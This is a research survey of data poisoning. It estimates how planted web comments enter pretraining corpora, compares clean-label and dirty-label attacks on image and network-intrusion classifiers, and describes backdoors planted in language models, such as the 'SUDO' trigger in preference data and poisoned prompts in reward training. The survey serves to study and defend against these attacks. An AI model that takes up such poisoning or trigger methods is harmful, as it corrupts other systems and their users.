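Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool can now check them. But websites often resize and re-encode pictures, and a hash check rejects these harmless changes too. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed randomizing the order of copying, or delaying each snapshot so editors have time to undo malicious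 edits. They estimated that editors would undo 90% of malicious edits with a one-day delay and 50% with a five-minute delay.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, and nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker who owns no websites could get text into that much larger part by commenting on other people's pages. They broke the inclusion probability into three factors:

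P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of a comment section and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they took copies of such pages and swapped real comments for planted ones, which were question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of them. They then ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying gives

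0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%, a difference too small to matter.)

The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. For example, a page in Portuguese fails the English filter regardless of what its comments say. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%.

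To turn the probability into effort, they borrow a result by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the final corpus needs about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. An "attempt" here means picking a page at random from the crawl, and 96.6% of those pages have nowhere to comment. Only some 6,500 of the 190,000 attempts would end with a comment on a page. The work of posting is therefore much smaller than the headline number suggests.

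Other factors raise the number of attempts needed. Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accept posts from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the inclusion probability drops to about 0.03% and the number of attempts rises to more than 800,000. The true number is probably between this and the earlier estimate, since many sites let people register. The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and it leaves out the chance that a moderator quickly deletes the comment or that the next crawl skips the page.

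Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But 0.13% is an upper bound, which an attacker would reach only by trying to poison every page in the crawl.

Adverts that networks place automatically almost never carry an attacker's text into Common Crawl, although anyone can buy them to appear on strangers' pages. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text adverts. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before a browser has run the scripts that fetch the adverts, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. Opening 10,000 pages in a real browser filled most of the slots, but three quarters of the adverts then sat in separate frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. A few slots contained text, all of it either Google's automatic suggestions or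 stray program code. The study left out sponsored articles, which appear as ordinary text but need the site owner's agreement.

Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how much poison survives this step, using 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each type. Rewriting destroyed nearly everything that depends on exact strings. Gibberish following a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and a pattern that teaches a model trained on it to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers meant to break a model's safety training kept their content in 70% of documents, but the trigger beside them survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. The rewriter is more likely to remove a meaningless string than a fluent opinion because the string looks like an error.

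### What the planted comments do to a model

Getting text into the corpus does little for an attacker if the model learns nothing from it. Graf and colleagues trained five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on Dolma 3 text mixed with comments that favour one name in a pair: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no poison, and repeated the test.

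A clean model preferred the attacker's choice 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
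| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The base models clearly learned the bias. At the highest poisoning rate, it was about equally strong in models of all sizes. At the lowest rate, it was stronger in larger models, perhaps because Graf and colleagues trained them on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted comments.

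Fine-tuning then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With 20 test questions per pair, a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from noise. The planted text in these runs looked like a chat transcript, which a developer could easily spot. Versions with plainer formatting biased the base models about as much, and the plainest had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

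Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than these and go through far more post-training, so a mild preference for one carmaker would probably not last if the trend continues. But the trend might not continue, and a preference between brands is a weak kind of poison.

The two halves of the study also assume different amounts of poison. The 190,000 attempts would place 250 documents, a number taken from experiments on backdoors, but the training runs used much more. The largest model learned from about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate amounts to 520,000 tokens. If a comment has around 50 tokens, that is about 10,000 comments, which would take about eight million attempts at a 0.13% success rate. The study therefore shows that comments can get into a training set and that enough of them shift a base model, but one attacker would struggle to do both at these rates.

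### Text that people have already planted

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming anyone, and tested posting only on copies of comment software that they ran themselves. They based their estimate on one open filtering pipeline, and the companies that train frontier models may crawl and filter differently.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced text that other people had already put online. Opponents of AI run crawler traps, which feed a crawler endless generated pages to waste its time, and at least one service that produces deliberately faulty text and code to spoil training data. Zhang and colleagues identified eight such sites from Reddit posts and found three of them in Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from these three sites, but only 14 came from the poisoning service.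 Most of the others came from a trap named Nepenthes, whose pages are nonsense assembled from real prose. Those pages are perhaps better described as contamination than as poisoning, because they are meant to waste a crawler's time rather than mislead a model.

Zhang and colleagues found one page from the Nepenthes trap in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. They searched the parts of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 of the trap's pages. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters passes about 3% of such pages. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence of inclusion because the page was found in the dataset itself, not in a simulation.

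How much poisoned text survives filtering also depends heavily on the pipeline. The filters of one well-known dataset kept 0.1% of a collection of text from the poisoning service, while FineWeb's kept 13.0% of the same collection and those of C4, an older dataset, kept 50.8%. These rates are for whole pages rather than comments, so they cannot replace Graf and colleagues' 5.5%. They suggest, however, that an inclusion probability calculated for one developer could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred for another.

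### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fewer people can contribute to post-training data than to the web. Contractors who write or rate answers have append access, and they also decide what counts as a good answer in their own batch. If a developer downloads a shared instruction dataset, everyone who contributed to it had append access, and whoever maintains it had write access until then. Users who vote on a chatbot's answers may also be adding training examples.

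User feedback is the most open of these routes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note that providers periodically update their models on it. Earlier studies of preference poisoning mostly let the attacker write both the prompt and the answer, which describes a dishonest contractor better than a user. A user writes the prompt and votes on the answer, but the model writes the answer itself. A malicious user can therefore only wait for the model to say something false, or steer it into saying it, and then vote for that answer.

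Hillel and colleagues simulated this with two open models of about seven billion parameters. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary preference data. They first measured an upper bound by putting the poisoned examples directly into the training set. The model then picked the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93% of open-ended answers, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report that an attacker limited to prompts and votes could also implant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits with hundreds of interactions.

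One person could easily cast 200 votes, but no single user of a popular chatbot could supply a tenth of its feedback, and a provider may discard votes that look odd or average them with many others. The experiment shows how preference training can change a model's factual answers once the votes are in the data.

Programming assistants collect a similar signal when users accept or reject suggested code. *FDI* (2024) describes itself as the first analysis of poisoning through that channel. Earlier work on code models focused on attackers who publish bad code in open-source repositories, the equivalent of planting a web page.

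No one seems to have made an estimate like Graf and colleagues' for post-training. It would require the share of votes that a provider trains on, the rate at which its checks catch a dishonest contractor, and the number of developers who still download a shared dataset after someone has tampered with it. Outsiders can reconstruct a web filter from published code, but companies hold most of these figures internally.

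## Clean and dirty labels in intrusion detection

A contractor who rates a chatbot's answers supplies the labels along with the data. Most outsiders who get traffic or text into a training set cannot, because someone else labels it. For classifiers, control over the labels greatly affects how much poisoned data an attack needs.

Let L(x) be the label that an honest and competent annotator would give to an example x. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a set P of examples in which

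y = L(x) for every (x, y) in P

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker controls the labels and makes y differ from L(x) for at least some examples. The simplest version is label flipping, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) defines as altering labels without changing the data itself.

In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker does not set the labels, and the labels are correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes the first condition, defining the term to mean that a trusted authority, rather than the attacker, labels the poisoned examples. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) emphasizes the second, and calls an attack label-consistent if every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person. It also lists older names for much the same idea, such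 as "defensible" and "plausible" attacks. The two conditions usually hold together, but in the decoy-flow attack on Polygraph the labels were wrong although the attacker did not set them.

### Why a wrong label is worth so much

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays another company to train an image classifier. The customer sends the data and the network's design, receives the trained weights, and checks their accuracy on images it held back. A dishonest trainer can relabel images, change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

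In a test on handwritten digits, the trainer added copies of some images with a small bright mark in one corner and labelled them as the wrong digit. The test covered all 90 pairs of true and false digits. In every case the network gave the chosen wrong answer on more than 99.9% of marked images, while its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A road-sign detector poisoned in the same way classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

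The wrong labels do most of the work here. Nothing else in a picture of a 7 suggests that the answer is 3, so the mark is the only feature from which the network can learn that answer. The arithmetic of training makes the effect stronger. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example pushes up the score of its labelled class with strength

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that class. If a partly trained network gives the false label a probability of 0.01, the mislabelled example pushes with strength 0.99. An honestly labelled example with p = 0.99 pushes with strength 0.01, about a hundredth as much.

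Turner and colleagues compared dirty-label and clean-label poisoning on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With wrong labels, 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the set) planted a very effective backdoor. They then put the trigger only on correctly labeled images from the attacker's target class. Even with 1,250 such images, a quarter of the class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The network could classify these images by their ordinary features, such as a bird's wings and beak, without relying much on the trigger.

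They altered the poisoned images slightly, so that the images were hard for a network to classify but still looked like a bird to a person. This made the trigger useful again. With 75 of these images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes, and a version with a fainter trigger needed at least 300. The poisoned network also classified the same images poorly once the trigger was removed, which supports the explanation.

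A clean-label attack needs more poisoned examples than a dirty-label attack, but it is harder to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set containing 100 mislabelled, poisoned images by how well each image fitted its label. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and their labels were obviously wrong on inspection.

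The attack by Shafahi and colleagues has no trigger. It makes a classifier misjudge one particular image t. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply submit t with the wrong label. Without that control, the attacker needs an image x that looks to people like an ordinary member of the wrong class, but that the network represents much as it represents t. Such an image makes this sum small:

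‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the network's internal representation, b is an ordinary image from the wrong class, and β sets how closely x must resemble b. An honest annotator gives x the same label as b. When the network learns that label, its decision boundary moves, and t may end up on the wrong side.

When training changed only the network's last layer, a single poisoned image caused the intended mistake in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this setting favoured the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. When they let every layer learn, the network adjusted its earlier layers and separated x from t again. The attack then took about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Those networks also started from pretrained weights.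 *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch.

Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples, or much more carefully crafted ones, but the attacker doesn't need access to the labels. They may also require more knowledge of the target. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model and its weights. Turner and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the architecture and has similar data, although a weaker version of their attack still worked when built with a different architecture and dataset. Both assumptions are reasonable for public image models but probably overstate what an attacker would know about a commercial intrusion detector.

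### Who could mislabel network traffic?

Label flipping can appear to destroy an intrusion detector's accuracy. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, by Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, tests it on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of recorded traffic. The detector learns eight classes of traffic, two in each of four rounds, and its replay buffer holds a sample of the records it has already learned from. After each round, the attacker gives every record in the buffer a wrong label. Accuracy falls from 99.95% to 0.53%.

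The "1% budget" in the abstract refers to the size of the buffer, which holds 1% of each class's training flows. The attacker flips every label in the buffer. Without a buffer, the same detector has an accuracy of 0.52%. That figure and the poisoned detector's accuracy are both about what a detector would score if it recognized only the two attacks from the last round, which make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows. Flipping the labels therefore reduced accuracy about as much as removing the buffer.

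The experiment also used a harsh schedule in which benign traffic appears only in the first round. On a more realistic schedule, with benign traffic in every round, the detector without a buffer finished at 77%. Ariffin and colleagues did not test label flipping on that schedule, where the collapse would probably have been milder. They note that an operator would notice such a failure at once, because operators watch accuracy.

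The attacker in this study can write to the stored examples or has compromised the process that labels them. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) assume similar access in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*. Their attacker has infected a company's network, wants to spread new malware through it, and has full access to the server that stores the training data. The attacker inserts flows that resemble the new malware's traffic and labels them benign. Three kinds of classifier became much worse at detecting that malware after retraining.

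Apruzzese and colleagues argue in the same paper that anyone who gets past a company's defences and can modify the detector doesn't need adversarial tricks. Access to the training server is not quite the same as access to the detector, and poisoned records might go unnoticed for longer than a disabled alarm. Still, the attacker must already have defeated much of the security the detector is meant to support. Large-scale label flipping requires even more access. *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023) tests detectors with a random 20% of the labels flipped, and few people other than the database's administrator could change that many.

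*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists people who might be able to change labels but nothing else in the data, including insiders at a data provider, people who tamper with the labelling software, and crowd workers. The first two are plausible for network traffic. Crowd workers are less likely to matter here because judging a network flow takes more expertise than judging a photograph.

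Federated detectors make it easier for an attacker to corrupt labels. Several organizations train a shared detector without pooling their traffic, and each labels its own, so a malicious participant doesn't have to break into a label store. In *BRFID* (2026), one participant flips labels in its own data to make the shared detector miss attacks. It doesn't need to know anything about the shared model or the other participants' data.

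*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) argues that label flipping suits systems in which the labelling itself is adversarial, such as product ratings. Votes on a chatbot's answers are more like product ratings than like the labels on a company's stored traffic.

### A clean-label attack on network flows

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, by Severi, Boboila and colleagues, considers an attacker who can only add traffic and has no control over the labels or the training software. The attacker has a small labelled sample of similar traffic, and in one version can also submit traffic to the classifier and see its predictions, but never its weights. The attacker tries to plant a backdoor that makes the classifier label malicious traffic as benign when a particular pattern of extra connections accompanies it.

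An attacker on an image classifier can paint a coloured square on a picture, but a network attacker has to find a pattern that the classifier will pick up and that real machines can generate. Severi and colleagues therefore start by estimating which features most influence the classifier's decisions. They choose values for those features that extra connections could produce, then search recorded traffic for a real, and therefore valid, sequence of connections that comes close to those values. Software under the attacker's control makes these connections amid benign activity, and the resulting records enter the training data labelled as benign.

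They tested two common kinds of model. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. The other was an ordinary feed-forward neural network. There were three datasets, all public research captures:

| Dataset | What the classifier must tell apart |
|---|---|
| CTU-13, Neris scenario | Botnet and normal traffic on a university network |
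| CIC IDS 2018, botnet scenario | Traffic of the Zeus and Ares malware and normal traffic |
| CIC ISCX 2016 | Video and file transfers, or video and chat |

The last dataset represents an office that bans some applications, where an employee might want video to look like chat.

On the CTU-13 data, the attack succeeded against the trees up to 70% of the time with 0.1% of the training points poisoned, and 95% of the time with 1% poisoned. Each point summarizes 30 seconds of traffic rather than a single connection. Severi and colleagues measured success on 200 test points that an unpoisoned model had classified correctly, and averaged the results of five runs. The poisoned models did almost as well on clean traffic, where their F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms) fell by less than 0.037 on average.

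The neural network resisted the attack better than the trees did. Severi and colleagues tried the original trigger, a shortened one, and one filled out by a statistical model to blend in with normal traffic. All three succeeded more than 80% of the time against the trees once the attacker had poisoned at least 0.5% of the points. Against the neural network, the original succeeded about 70% of the time and the shortened one only about 40%. The blended trigger did slightly better than 70%, but the statistical model can produce connections that TCP would not allow. Across experiments, triggers with more connections tended to succeed more often.

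An attacker who couldn't query the classifier could instead estimate the important features by training a decision tree on their own sample. On average, this worked at least as well as repeatedly querying the target. This removes one objection to clean-label attacks, that they require close knowledge of the model.

The other datasets gave broadly similar results, but their poisoning rates alone can make the training sets seem much larger than they were. In the chat and video task, 0.1% of the training set is a single point.

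Severi and colleagues note that two earlier studies used much higher poisoning rates, starting at 2% in one and around 20% in the other. Their own clean-label attack works at 0.1%, which shows that such attacks don't always need a high rate. The comparison doesn't establish that clean-label attacks on traffic need less poisoned data than dirty-label ones, because the earlier researchers may never have looked for the minimum. A direct test would run both kinds on the same traffic and classifier, as Turner and colleagues did with images.

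The experiment probably overstates how well the attack would work in practice, because the attacker's labelled sample was 15% of the same capture that supplied the test traffic. An outsider would rarely have such a close match. A real network might also change between the poisoning and the next retraining.

It is also debatable whether the labels are clean. In the basic version of the attack, the extra connections are copied from recordings of the malicious traffic. A poisoned point therefore describes a machine that did some ordinary work and also made botnet-style connections under the control of the attacker's software. An annotator who knew this might well label the point malicious, in which case the condition y = L(x) holds only for an annotator who knows less about where the connections came from.

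People can label a picture of a bird by looking at it, but they can't judge network traffic that way. Labels in research captures tend to depend instead on which machines carried malware. If a company found the attacker's software on a machine, it would have good reason to relabel everything that machine had sent. So the attacker doesn't need access to the labels, but does need a foothold in the network that goes unnoticed until the detector is retrained.

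*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes an attacker who contributes only poisoned benign traffic. The label "benign" is correct if that traffic does nothing harmful. The attacker alters packets without breaking the network protocol and cannot access the software that turns packets into features. The attack still worked across several datasets and models with 1% or less of the training data poisoned.

### When being collected is the label

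An anomaly detector's training data has no labels to flip. The detector treats all of that traffic as normal, so collecting traffic for training effectively labels it normal.

An attacker might send harmless but odd traffic for several weeks so that the detector learns to treat it as normal. The implicit label "benign" is correct for this traffic, but it would be wrong for a real intrusion that went unnoticed while the operator was collecting training data. Both attacks require the same access, the ability to send packets, and the attacker controls no labels in either. If "clean" means that the attacker did not set the labels, nearly every attack on an anomaly detector is clean-label.

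The main exception is when an operator screens the traffic before training. Each decision to keep or discard a record is in effect a label, and an insider could tamper with it.

The reason clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples also doesn't apply to anomaly detectors. In an image classifier, a correctly labelled example has little effect because the model already classifies it correctly. An anomaly detector that learns by reconstructing its input has large errors on any unusual traffic, harmless or not, and these produce large corrections to the model. There is no malicious class in training to counteract them. The effect of the traffic depends on how unusual it is and how much of it there is.

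*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, shows how much harm wrong implicit labels can do. They mixed attack traffic into training sets that were meant to contain only normal traffic. On the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, an autoencoder's F1 score fell from 0.63 with clean training data to 0.53 with 5% attack traffic and 0.42 with 12%. They drew the attack traffic at random instead of choosing it to do damage, so this tests contamination more than poisoning. They point out that an intrusion already under way when data collection begins could have the same effect.

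Traffic models pretrained on unlabelled data fall between the two fields because they analyse network traffic but are trained like language models. They first learn general patterns from a large body of unlabelled traffic, then a particular task from a smaller labelled set. A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 of poisoning attacks on such models.

The nearest case is a smaller experiment by Severi and colleagues. They trained an autoencoder on CTU-13 traffic without labels, used its compressed version of the traffic as features, and trained a neural network on those features with labels. The same general attack became much weaker:

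| Training examples poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1.3% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 40.6% | 63.4% |

Severi and colleagues had expected the unlabelled stage to weaken the attack. An autoencoder retains features that help it reconstruct traffic in general, so it may discard a rare trigger. However, they also changed the input from 30-second summaries to blocks of 100 connections and fixed the trigger at 50 connections. These changes may explain some of the drop.

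The unlabelled and labelled stages used the same training data, so the attacker's traffic could influence both. Someone who plants web pages to poison a language model's pretraining normally reaches only the unlabelled stage. An attacker with the same limit on a traffic model would have to create an association that survives later training on clean, labelled examples, which is probably harder than anything in this experiment.

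## What counts as a label in language-model training

At every stage of language-model training, the label is whatever the training software treats as the right answer to a given input. Pretraining resembles training an anomaly detector, in that collecting the data also labels it. Later stages use something closer to a traffic classifier's labels.

| Stage | Input | Label | Who sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
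| Pretraining | The text so far | The next token | Whoever wrote the document |
| Instruction tuning | A request | The response | Whoever wrote the example: a contractor, a user or another model |
| Preference training | A request and two answers | Which answer is better | Whoever compared them |
| Reinforcement learning | A task and the model's own attempt | The reward | A program, or a model trained on earlier comparisons |

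### One author for input and label

A web page of n tokens gives the model n − 1 prediction exercises. In each one, the input is x₁ … xₜ₋₁ and the label is xₜ, and the page's author wrote both. No annotator could correct the label, because it is defined as the token that came next on this page. If a page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is the right label even though the statement is false.

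A poisoned page is therefore clean-label in that its labels are accurate, and dirty-label in that the attacker chose them freely. Every poisoned page fits both descriptions, so neither helps a defender.

In practice the attacker has something close to dirty-label power. As with a mislabelled image, training changes the model most when the model gave the label a low probability, so a model that expects "Canberra" changes a lot when the next word is "Sydney". Someone who could never relabel a company's images can get this effect by publishing a page, although every accurate page about Australia trains the model in the opposite direction.

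### Responses as labels

In instruction tuning, another person can check the label. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered a developer who collects training examples from the public and an attacker who submits 50 to 500 of them without seeing the model's weights. The attacker wants the model to classify as positive any text that mentions a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond".

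Wan and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Tk-Instruct, on ten datasets of sentiment and toxicity judgements, with about 500 examples from each, and spread the poison over five of them. They then tested it on 13 other tasks, using negative texts with the trigger phrase inserted. With 100 dirty-label examples (negative texts labelled positive) in the training data, the model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. With 100 clean-label examples, which were correctly labelled, it misclassified 55.6%. The error rate rose to 71.6% with 200 clean-label examples and 77.6% with 400, still lower than with 100 dirty-label examples.

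Their method of choosing poison explains the gap. They approximated the language model with a simple classifier that gives each phrase a weight. If the phrase occurs c times in a text labelled positive, training raises its weight in proportion to

c(1 − p)

where p is the probability the classifier already gave to "positive". The best poison repeats the phrase and looks negative to the model. A dirty-label attacker can use openly hostile texts, for which p is close to 0. A clean-label attacker needs texts that really are positive but that the model misreads, such as a review whose writer found the characters bland but thought James Bond saved the film. Turner and colleagues did much the same with pictures when they made birds that were hard for a network to recognise and easy for a person.

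Poisoned examples are easier to find when the model has a high loss on them. In a test with dirty-label poison, Wan and colleagues removed half of the poisoned examples by discarding the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. The filter worked only if they measured the loss early in training, because a model trained for longer has learned the poisoned examples too.

Sentiment has a right answer, but many requests to a chatbot don't. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) observes that open-ended question answering has no ground-truth labels. For such requests it seems natural to replace the single correct label L(x) with a set A(x), containing every response that a competent annotator would accept, and to call an example clean if

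y ∈ A(x)

A(x) contains one number when the prompt asks for a sum, but a practically unlimited number of stories when it asks for a story. An attacker can therefore choose among acceptable stories without ever submitting a bad one.

### Rankings as labels

In preference training, the dirty label is a dishonest ranking. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assume the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and compares two of the model's answers. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds the trigger word "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to behave safely until a user types the trigger word, and then to comply with any request.

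The ranking affects the chatbot through a reward model, a separate network trained on the ranking to score answers as the annotators would. The chatbot is then trained on the same prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering an existing set of about 42,500 comparisons and training open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs containing the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered that to 43%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

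Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only once the attacker had poisoned around 5% of the comparisons, and model size made no visible difference. Letting the chatbot practise for twice as long, or limiting the attack to one topic such as murder, lowered this to 3%. While the chatbot practises, the attacker controls some of the prompts but neither writes nor ranks the answers.

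Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical, and they also assume that nobody checks the annotators' work. Checking might not help much, though, because the dataset is supposed to contain harmful requests, so finding them isn't evidence of poisoning, and honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. A wrong label on a picture of a stop sign is much easier to notice than a deliberately wrong ranking.

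*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024) later applied the same attack to direct preference optimization and three related methods. These methods train the chatbot on people's judgements without a separate reward model, so they lack the indirect step that seemed to protect the chatbot in the earlier experiment. Baumann questions how robust they are. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025), a study of user votes, the attacker is an ordinary user instead of a hired annotator.

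### Rewards as labels

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the reward determines which of them it learns from. Researchers studied poisoned rewards in robots and simulated environments before studying them in chatbots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) summarises several such attacks, which are effectively dirty-label poisoning because the attacker inserts a trigger into some of the system's observations and alters the rewards that follow.

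Many language-model developers now use verifiable rewards. A program runs the model's code or compares its answer to a maths problem with the known solution, so there is no annotator to corrupt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can still plant a backdoor by adding training prompts, without changing the program that checks the answers.

Each of their poisoned prompts combines a checkable problem with a harmful request, and the wording leads the model to skip the problem if it refuses the request. The program looks only at the answer to the problem. The model makes eight attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of the others:

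Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts comply and solve the problem, earning 1 each, and the other six refuse and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each compliant attempt scores about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. Training on these scores makes compliance more likely, so the next round of attempts probably contains more of it. If all eight refuse, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the attack works only if safety training has left at least a small chance of compliance.

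The attack needed 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training set. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on maths complied with 67.1% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 15.6% for the same model trained without the poisoned prompts. Poisoning hardly changed the model's maths scores or its behaviour without the trigger. The four other open models in the study, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave similar results.

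The rewards in this experiment are all correct, since the model did solve the problems it got credit for. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is a clean-label attack. But the prompts contain open requests for harmful material and instructions that no ordinary maths problem needs, so anyone who read a few of them would object. In image classification, correct labels usually go with inconspicuous data, but here the labels are correct and the data is conspicuous.

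### Looking ordinary

A developer filtering web pages for pretraining has no labels to check and decides only whether each page is worth keeping, which depends little on whether its statements are true. A poisoned page therefore has to look ordinary enough to get past the filters and the occasional human reader. Its ordinary appearance helps it pass inspection, as a correct label does for a poisoned image in image classification.

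A page's oddness is a less precise property than a label's correctness because it is a matter of degree, and one company's filters may accept a page that another's reject. It also doesn't depend on whether the page states a falsehood or acts out some bad behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of poison declaration-based and demonstration-based.

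Attacks on image classifiers became harder when the poisoned images had to carry correct labels, and attacks on pretraining may likewise be harder when the poisoned text has to read as ordinary prose. The evidence from Graf and colleagues' planted comments is mixed. Plain claims mostly survived rewriting, but the plainest comments had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

All of those comments stated the opinion they were meant to teach, so a reader who knew what to look for could have found them. Text that teaches a model something without mentioning it would be harder for defenders to deal with.

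### A lesson missing from the text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) studies how the owner of a dataset can prove that somebody trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response. A model that gives the response to the prompt has almost certainly learned from the owner's data. The simplest way to teach a model the response is to put the prompt and response in the dataset, but then a developer can find them there or stop the model from repeating its training text word for word.

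They instead searched for other texts that would have the same effect on the model. Training on any text moves the model's weights in some direction, which its gradient describes. Bouaziz and colleagues computed the gradient that the secret would produce, then adjusted the tokens of a poisoned text to maximise

cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(poison))

This measure equals 1 when the two texts move the weights in exactly the same direction. The method resembles the clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues, in which the network represented a poisoned image much like a different image, but it compares the weight updates that two texts cause.

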